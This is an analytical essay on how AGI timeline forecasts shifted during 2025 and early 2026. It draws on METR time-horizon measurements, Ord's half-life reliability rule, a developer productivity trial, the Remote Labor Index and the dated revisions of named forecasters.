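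Skilled professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock, and METR took an average of the successful times as each task's length. For the others, researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

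Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. The success rate is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

By this measure agents improved quickly during 2025. METR (2026) later re-estimated some of the results with a revised set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released in 2025 | 50% horizon, original tasks | Uncertainty range | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
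|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 min | 28–94 min | 60 min |
| o3 | April | 94 min | 48–165 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 min | 68–281 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 min | 110–1,268 min | 320 min |

On the original tasks, the horizon grew about fivefold in nine months. It doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven in METR's long-run trend, but the range for Opus 4.5 is too wide to give much confidence in the exact pace. Only 14 of the original tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just six of those.

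The horizon is also based on a newcomer's speed. When METR timed fixes to problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the success rates of AI agents fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of work for someone who knew the project well. This accounts for much of the gap between METR's agents and Karpathy's employee, who has been with the company for months.

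### From a half-life to a date

A 50% success rate is too low for most employers. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's horizon at higher success rates from its 50% horizon. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, and cannot recover from failure, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

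Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to his rule given the noise. He noticed that people do better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the rule would give about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed over 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average mixes strong and weak performers.

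Under his rule, each extra nine of reliability divides the time horizon by ten. Recovering that takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years at METR's long-run pace. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla work out to 20 to 30 months each. The match may be a coincidence, but the march of nines doesn't contradict METR's trend.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of when an agent might do a month-long software task, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. The estimate starts from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes in November 2025 and uses both METR's long-run doubling time and the faster one METR estimated for the period since 2023.

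| Required success rate on month-long tasks | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 4.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 99% | 6.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 99.9% | 8.5 years | 5.2 years |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade is close to the bottom of the slow column. Someone who applied the same high standard but believed in the faster trend would get a date around 2031. The calculation covers only self-contained software tasks that a program can grade, and a job involves much more than that.

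### Nearly five hours, or 27 minutes

Opus 4.5 did not fit Ord's rule. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, older models had about the same 80% horizon. The record 50% horizon was therefore little help to people who wanted an agent to succeed 80% of the time.

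A low 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 broke down on long tasks. The two published horizons imply a slope, β, of about 0.58, which makes METR's fitted curve very flat. The curve gives a 33% success rate on a 16-hour task, whereas Ord's constant failure rate gives 10%. Compared with a constant failure rate, the model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones.

Differences between tasks would produce such a curve. Ord had warned that if some tasks are inherently riskier per minute than others, the average over all of them will fall more slowly than any constant failure rate allows. Suppose that the agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the other 70%. Its success rate on 27-minute tasks is then

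0.3 × 2^(−27/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−27/600) ≈ 0.80,

and on 289-minute tasks it is

0.3 × 2^(−289/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−289/600) ≈ 0.50.

These two made-up kinds of task reproduce both of METR's figures, which shows that an agent can have a short 80% horizon because it consistently fails at certain kinds of task, even if it makes few random mistakes. Many other mixtures would also reproduce the figures, so the example doesn't show which tasks Opus 4.5 tended to fail.

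If failures are random and the user can recognise a good result, an agent with a 50% success rate will produce one within three attempts 87.5% of the time, so unreliability only means using more computing power. In the mixture above, three attempts at a 289-minute task succeed only about 68% of the time, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks the agent can't do. An employer could still give the agent the other 70% of tasks, but only if they knew in advance which ones those were.

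METR's failure records suggest that random slips were already becoming less important. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by o1. The most common cause of o1's failures was giving up too early, which accounted for 16. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though scores on messy and tidy tasks rose at a similar rate.

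Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's revised tasks with a method that doesn't assume difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement.

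An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this flat stretch. A model whose success rate stays near 80% on tasks from 2 to 30 minutes long could have an 80% horizon anywhere in that range, depending on a few lucky or unlucky attempts. The lack of growth in 80% horizons at the end of 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of stalled reliability than it looks.

### Experienced developers with AI tools

An unreliable agent can also slow its user down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the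 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools are not capable or useful, although its own recent work had shown models completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true because the tasks differed. METR's benchmark tasks start from nothing and end when a program accepts the answer. In the trial, the developers already knew their projects very well, and the models had to fit their changes into years of existing code, much as the agents had to fit theirs into nanochat.

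METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR considered even these figures unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take him 20 hours by hand and AI only two. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Developers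 who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for its size.

A questionnaire avoids these problems, but it relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the trial showed they misjudge. In May, METR (2026) asked people how much more valuable AI made their work. They said it made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR was sceptical of figures this high. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

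The trial has little direct bearing on AGI because it measured how much early-2025 tools helped experts, not whether an AI could do the work alone. It is more relevant to forecasts such as Kokotajlo's, in which automated coding speeds up AI research, because researchers at AI companies may also have overestimated how much AI was helping them at the start of 2025. But a tool that slows down experts who have to check its work can still become an agent that needs no checking, and the trial does not show how long that will take.

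### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, came closer to Karpathy's test of whether anyone would hire an agent. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. Half had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. AI agents received the client's original brief and files, and human judges compared their work with the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, did an acceptable job on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

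The score is closer to what METR's horizons imply than it first appears. By Ord's rule, an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes would complete about 3% of tasks that take a person eleven and a half hours. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks are mostly software, while many of the freelance projects required an agent to judge by eye whether a drawing or a video looked right. Some projects failed for basic reasons, such as corrupted files and missing parts.

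The Index tests whether agents can deliver a finished project, and in 2025 they almost never could. It does not test whether they can learn a client's preferences over months. It also could not show how fast agents were improving, because every agent scored close to zero. Agents from two companies could have been a year apart in ability and both failed at nearly everything. The Index will be more useful for judging timelines once its scores start to rise.

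### What was new in October

Without an earlier dated estimate from Karpathy, nobody can tell whether his timeline changed in 2025. Most of his reasons predated that year. He had learned about the march of nines at Tesla, which he left in 2022, and about attempting agents too early at OpenAI before that. His trouble with nanochat was new, but it was little evidence for long timelines over short ones. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* does not arrive until March 2027, so an agent that couldn't cope with unusual research code in October 2025 was compatible with both Kokotajlo's forecast and Karpathy's.

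The public reaction was much larger than the news. Fortune (2025) quoted the chief executive of a prediction-market company who thought that if the interview didn't burst the AI bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, a technology podcast host, said that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash", and noted that ten years was about what Altman had implied in September 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at San Francisco AI parties, but still optimistic compared with those of the growing number of sceptics. Mowshowitz complained that people were now calling a decade a long timeline, when many had previously given the same estimate without anyone considering it sceptical.

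The tests did produce observations that nobody had before 2025. METR's 50% horizons were the most useful for telling timelines apart, because someone who expected progress to stall would have predicted slower growth than the seven-month trend. The horizons grew faster, which favoured earlier dates. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes favoured later dates for anyone who thought that reliability was the bottleneck, though less strongly once Nguyen and Fithian had shown how little difficulty changes over that range. The developer trial surprised its participants, but hardly any forecaster's date depended on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved an expert time. Anyone who in July 2025 took the slowdown as a reason for a later AGI date would have had to reconsider by February, when METR's best guess was that the tools now made developers faster.

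## Who moved their estimate in 2025, by how much and for what stated reason

Few people published enough dated estimates in 2025 to show how much their timelines changed. The best record comes from the AI Futures Project, which went through years of statements by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and listed their median dates for AGI, mostly with the reasons they gave at the time. Both use AGI to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

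Three other estimates have both a starting point and a later figure. Nikola Jurkovic, who developed the benchmarks-and-gaps method for *AI 2027* with Lifland, gave his in a forum comment quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt gave his in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The third is the pooled Metaculus forecast, and Wiblin gives its dates at the start and end of the year. In the table, a year given without a month counts as the middle of that year, following the AI Futures Project's convention.

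| Forecaster and milestone | When | Estimate | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median for AGI | Jan 2025 | 2027 | none since 2022 | |
| | Feb 2025 | 2028 | 1 year later | benchmarks-and-gaps argument, with the pretraining slowdown behind it |
| | Aug 2025 | end of 2029 | 1.5 years later | better timelines models, and progress slightly slower than expected |
| | Nov 2025 | 2030 | 0.5 years later | progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
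| | Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | 0.5 years later | none recorded; the new model had just come out |
| Lifland, median for AGI | Dec 2024 | 2032 | 3 years earlier | early runs of the first model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| | Apr 2025 | 2031 | 1 year earlier | both versions of that model gave early dates |
| | Jul 2025 | 2033 | 2 years later | corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| | Nov 2025 | 2035 | 2 years later | first results of the new model |
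| | Jan 2026 | Jan 2035 | 0.5 years earlier | new model's output, adjusted by judgement |
| Jurkovic, median for AI that can automate over 95% of remote jobs from 2022 | Jul 2025 | about 4 years away | was about 3 years away | a single research result |
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research and development | Aug 2025 | 15% by start of 2029, 45% by start of 2033 | was 25% and 50% in January | no unusually fast progress in 2025 |
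| Metaculus, median for the first general AI system | Jan 2026 | Nov 2033 | was July 2031 a year before | none (pooled forecast) |

Kokotajlo's median was two and a half years away in January 2025 and five years away a year later. His estimates had previously moved much further in the other direction. On the project's reconstruction, his median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was only back to where it had been in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his estimate in 2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

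### Slower than the optimists had hoped

Kokotajlo moved his estimate in February 2025 because of the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Epoch AI notes, for example, that RE-Bench problems are tidy, provide quick feedback and rarely require doing several jobs at once, while AI researchers work in software with millions of lines of code. Someone who had assumed that automated research would follow almost directly from a high score would get a later date after accounting for each gap. But the gaps had existed since METR designed the benchmark, and reports of the pretraining slowdown had circulated since late 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. His February move therefore looks more like the result of further thought than a response to a new observation.

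At the start of the year, Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning, together with larger training runs, might bring very fast progress. That could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, but he thought the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by growth closer to the old rate. He told a reader on Redwood Research's site that most of the change in his estimate did not come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write.

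His lower figure for 2029 follows from a chain of estimates. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, so an agent that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time was roughly four years away. Getting there by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Once such an agent existed, he expected AI to need about two more years to do all the engineering in AI research, and then perhaps three months to a year and a half to do the rest. Very few combinations of these timings finish before 2029.

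The same data also gave him a reason to raise his probability of automation by 2033, because steady growth at or above the old trend made him more confident that such growth would continue. He gave more weight to the absence of a surge, and lowered the probability by only five points.

Kokotajlo discussed this with Greenblatt that August, agreed with the direction of the change, and gave the end of 2029 as his own median. He saw about a 35% chance that progress would accelerate enough to halve Greenblatt's average doubling time for horizons before the month-long milestone, while Greenblatt saw a 10% or 15% chance. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between that milestone and automated engineering. Neither disagreement was about whether models learn on the job.

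### Corrections and "downlift"

Lifland gave two reasons for moving his estimate from 2031 to 2033 in July. One was that the team had corrected its timelines model after an outsider published a long criticism of its structure and code, some of which the team accepted. Lifland first thought the corrections would not move the overall median much, then added that they plausibly would. Correcting the April model was a good reason to change the forecast, but it added no new evidence about AI.

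The other reason, "downlift" (slang for a tool making its user slower), refers to METR's trial with experienced developers. Kokotajlo said the trial had lengthened his timelines too. Jurkovic wrote in the same month that "one of the most important results for my personal timelines to date" was a big part of why his median had moved from about three years away to about four. He does not name the result in the quotation, but the developer trial is the most likely candidate.

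Results from sixteen programmers could move these forecasts because all three men expected AI to speed up AI research well before it could do the research alone. Lifland told Filan that in *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% as early as the beginning of 2026. If the tools of early 2025 were slowing down some of their users, that speedup was starting from a lower point than the scenario assumed. Someone like Ege Erdil, whose forecast depends much less on AI speeding up its own development, had little reason to change it.

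### The model of December 2025

At the end of the year, AI Futures Project replaced its two earlier methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts milestones from full automation of coding (the "automated coder") to superintelligence. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did. The team attributes a significant part of the difference to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

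Suppose the remaining research would take people six years without AI. If AI doubles their average speed, they finish in three years. If it makes them only 20% faster, they finish in five, a two-year difference even though the research itself is the same.

Wiblin adds that each improvement to AI makes the next one harder to find, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. He says the first round of modelling missed this, and that including it moved the team's timelines later by one to two years.

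The new model is also very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can yet check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The METR researcher admired the attempt to model the process in detail but thought the model far too sensitive to this parameter, and built an alternative with eight parameters.

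A rough calculation shows how one number can do this. Start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025 and suppose, for illustration, that an automated coder needs a horizon of 100 working years, or about 200,000 hours. That takes a little over 15 doublings. If the first takes 131 days, the date depends on how long the later ones take:

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time needed | Date reached |
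|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.9 years | 2028 |
| the same length | 5.5 years | 2031 |
| 10% longer | 11.9 years | 2037 |

The data up to 2025 fit all three rows reasonably well, because a 10% difference is hard to see over a few noisy doublings. Forecasters have to choose among them largely by judgement, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had chosen differently.

The forecasters adjust the model's output. Lifland's median for the automated coder is about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AGI is about a year and a half earlier. He thinks the model overestimates the time between the two because it leaves out AI's help in designing hardware and its effect on the wider economy. Without that adjustment, his January median for AGI would have been mid-2036.

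Continual learning is not one of the model's milestones, so it can affect the dates mainly through the time horizon, either by slowing the horizon's growth or by raising the horizon that an automated coder would need. METR's tasks are poorly suited to detecting the first effect, because an agent can do well on them without being able to learn on the job. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that continual learning is a separate obstacle, horizons could keep doubling for years without progress on it, and a forecaster would have to add the delay manually.

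### How much of each slip is the calendar

If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, each year without it moves the median one year later. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median should have moved one year later between January 2025 and January 2026. It moved about three and a half years, so about two and a half of them reflect a change of mind. His distribution was probably more peaked than a constant yearly chance implies, in which case the passage of time explains even less of the shift.

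The size of Lifland's change depends on the starting date. Between December 2024 and January 2026, his median moved two and a half years later, and a little over one of those years could be due to the 13 months that passed. Measured from April 2025, it moved three and a half years later in nine months. April is the usual starting point because *AI 2027* came out then, but his median that month was also the earliest he ever gave. Part of the shift after April reversed a change he had made based on a model that the team later corrected.

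Jurkovic estimated the number of years until AGI rather than the date it would arrive. Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI would always give the same number of years, so a change from three years to four moves the estimated date later by one year more than the time that had passed.

Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by 2033 from 50% to 45%. Some of that drop comes from the passage of time. If he had spread the 25% evenly over the four years to 2029, seven and a half months without full automation would have reduced his estimates to about 22% and 48%. Time therefore accounts for at most three of the ten points he took off the earlier date and two of the five he took off the later one. The true share is smaller, because he can hardly have thought automation as likely in early 2025 as in 2028.

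Of the 2025 shifts, the one in the Metaculus median may be the weakest evidence of changed beliefs about AI, because the pooled distribution was so wide that the passage of time alone could explain most of it. The median moved later by about two and a third years. Removing the roughly 16% of probability that fell in the twelve months after February 2025 and rescaling the rest moves it about two years. That leaves only a few months for any change in what forecasters believed, though Wiblin presents the move as a fair reflection of the mood in the industry. The calculation treats thousands of separate predictions as one opinion, and many of the forecasters probably came and went during the year, so it can't rule out a real shift that some other change offset.

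### Benchmark scores came in about as expected

Around the start of 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted how AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start, with o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
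| SWE-bench Verified (faults in Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer screen) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two tests, too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about two. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so a group with short timelines had forecast the year's progress roughly correctly, at least on these tests. People who lengthened their estimates in the second half of 2025 did not do so because scores had come in low.

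Greenblatt had thought that a Cybench score of perhaps 75% to 80% by August would be one sign of very fast progress. AI reached 82% by December, a few months late. He had also hoped models would get close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, but they fell short of the median forecast. Epoch AI could not fully explain the shortfall and did not think forecasters should give it much weight.

The surprising result was revenue. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents were assuming two- to threefold growth, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct figure. Actual growth was nearly fivefold.

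Patel had written that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thought benchmark results largely supported this popular account but offered revenue as a possible exception, since spending on AI had grown faster than even an unusually bullish group had forecast. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, and Patel could reply, as he did in December, that the total was still tiny next to what knowledge workers earn. But it is hard to count that year's sales as a reason for moving AGI later.

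### The year in the title

Press coverage of the new model in early 2026 exaggerated and oversimplified the team's change of mind. The AI Futures Project objected to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror* and *Inc.*, which together made three mistakes.

The most common mistake in the articles was to compare the scenario's 2027, which was a most likely year, with the new model's central date or Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, so it moved about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Counting from 2027 overstates the change by a year.

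The new model's central date, as displayed on the website, was the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median value, which can differ a good deal from the model's median date. Suppose two breakthroughs have to come one after the other, each with a 10% chance per year once work on it begins. Each has a median wait of 6.6 years. Adding these gives about 13 years, but the median wait for the pair is about 16, because a long wait for either one makes the total long.

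Several articles also presented the website's dates as Kokotajlo's, although the default settings were labelled as Lifland's. Lifland's own median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The third mistake was to suggest that the team had ever been confident of 2027. The team conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied any error.

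### Who named continual learning

None of the four named forecasters in the table gave continual learning as the reason for a revision. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt cited the pace of progress, the structure of their forecasting models and the evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers. Metaculus forecasts have no common stated reason. Wiblin lists models' failure to learn as people do among the long-standing worries that people discussed more in the second half of the year. He says the lack of much visible progress on the problem in 2025 was a bearish sign for some people. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's post did link continual learning to a change in his forecast, but his median had moved earlier, by perhaps a year. Rumours of progress on continual learning were among his reasons to expect more investment in computing power.

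Other forecasters already had long estimates and kept them. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, put his median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) wrote that most of the world would find this aggressive, since an economist such as William Nordhaus might allow more than a century for transformative AI. His joint interview with co-founder Tamay Besiroglu on Patel's podcast was titled *AGI is still 30 years away*, about ten years longer than Erdil's written estimate. Erdil disagrees with Lifland mainly about what benchmarks measure, so scores could rise as expected throughout 2025 without giving him a reason to shorten his estimate.

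Yann LeCun's doubts also didn't depend on anything that happened in 2025, since he had already declared language models doomed in 2024. The same is true of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been criticising neural networks on similar grounds since long before ChatGPT. Both argue mainly that the current approach is wrong, and that argument doesn't produce a median date that could move later.

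FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, had expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did. It repeated that view in October, for reasons that concern companies' priorities more than what models can learn. The scenario requires a leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own researchers, but FutureSearch saw OpenAI turning towards video and shopping, and only Anthropic concentrating on using coding agents to speed up its own work. It called this light evidence and admitted that a take-off in 2029 or 2032 would mean its co-authors had been closer.

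At the other extreme, Anthropic did not move its estimate either. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (start of November 2025) that Anthropic was the only AI company he knew of with an official AGI date, and he was sceptical of that date.

Karpathy had published no earlier date to move from, so he fits best with the people who restated a long estimate. Patel is harder to place. He is the only prominent forecaster who both named continual learning and said that his timelines had lengthened, in the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. If his estimated chance of AGI by 2040 fell from 70% to 60%, he moved less than Kokotajlo or Lifland, neither of whom gave continual learning as a reason.

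## What agents could do after December 2025 and how forecasts moved back

In late December 2025, about two months after his interview with Patel, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had tried the newest coding agents. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin uses the post as his first example of how quickly opinion reversed. His earlier episode, on why timelines had lengthened, came out during that reversal, and he calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published.

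### Karpathy's view after December

The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He said in January that agents, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that stay coherent for longer and keep going through large tasks.

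Andrej Karpathy's example was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it met and delivered a finished program. He said this would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In March, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Karpathy was in a "state of psychosis" trying to find out what was possible.

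The February post also mentioned "a number of asterisks", or caveats, several of which he had listed in January. He wrote that agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, don't ask when they are confused, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk", and he thought people still had to supply direction, judgement and taste. Some of these faults resemble the ones he met while writing nanochat, but by January he no longer thought they outweighed the benefits.

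The dashboard was also an easier test than nanochat. Many programmers have written dashboards, so the weekend project has little bearing on his October complaint about code nobody has written before.

The reports of these posts give no new date for AGI, and Karpathy could have kept his ten-year estimate without contradicting himself. That estimate was for an agent that could replace an employee, which he thought would require gains in both intelligence and memory. His posts of early 2026 describe a large gain in intelligence, at least in programming, but none in memory. According to The Decoder's headline, he called agents "useless" in October, but this overstates the reversal, since he was already using them every day.

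### Why steady progress could feel sudden

Wiblin found no breakthrough behind the December agents. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other missing pieces people had discussed in the autumn. He attributes the agents' improvement to companies putting more data and computing power into their best models and making reinforcement learning on coding their top priority. The chance of a mistake at each step fell until handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself.

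A gradual improvement in agents could produce a sudden change in programmers' habits. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes two. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole job anyway. On Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes succeeds at such a job about 30% of the time, so delegating it takes an average of 2 + 0.70 × 4 = 4.8 hours, which is longer than doing it by hand. An agent with Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes, about twice as long, succeeds about 56% of the time, and the average falls to about 3.8 hours, slightly less than doing the job by hand.

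Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, fits this account. Wiblin reads it as showing that progress became two to three times faster in September 2024 and continued at that pace, with no break at the end of 2025. Karpathy's impression was that the models' intelligence had suddenly got ahead of the tools and working practices around it, which also suggests that the improvement came from the models.

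Wiblin's claim that the obstacles remained is right about continual learning but doesn't fit reliability. He lists a hundredfold gain in reliability among the things people thought agents needed, and he explains that agents became useful because they made fewer mistakes. They did so without any new ability to remember what they had learned, which fits Ryan Greenblatt's view in June 2025 that other weaknesses mattered more for most tasks.

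Wiblin also withdrew part of his January argument about the cost of longer thinking. He had suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. A later Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks found that the cost of having an AI complete one had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. Models write far more than they used to mainly because people give them bigger jobs. At 3%, a company could let a model think about 30 times longer before a person became cheaper. Wiblin cautions that this is one analysis of one benchmark. The analysis is consistent with Ord's finding that longer answers produced most of the improvement on a fixed question, but it weakens the conclusion that progress must soon become too expensive to use.

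### A working week on METR's tasks

METR's time horizons continued to grow until its tasks could no longer measure them precisely. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 from two months before. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR's David Rein told readers that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The difficulty of the long tasks was also uncertain, because METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By July, Wiblin could say only that the best models often completed tasks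 of 12 to 24 hours.

He also passed on a rule of thumb that METR uses internally. Of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model completes about a third every time, a third some of the time and a third never. If it succeeds half the time on the middle group, the average is 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%. Allowing three attempts at each task raises that to only

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 62.5%,

and unlimited attempts can't raise it above 67%. If failures were purely random, three attempts would give 87.5%. An employer could use such an agent for many tasks but could not dismiss everyone who does them, because someone has to do the third that the agent never completes.

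On 20 November, METR published results from a new collection of tasks, some of which would take people far longer to finish. The report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every 131 days would have given about 33 hours a year later. The week and the 33 hours come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but growth had clearly not slowed. If it continues at the new rate, horizons will reach a working month of 167 hours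 in about seven months.

METR also tested models on tasks that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is close to what researchers at AI companies do, so this result matters more for forecasts of automated research than a poor result in bookkeeping would. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but he thought the subject needed much more work.

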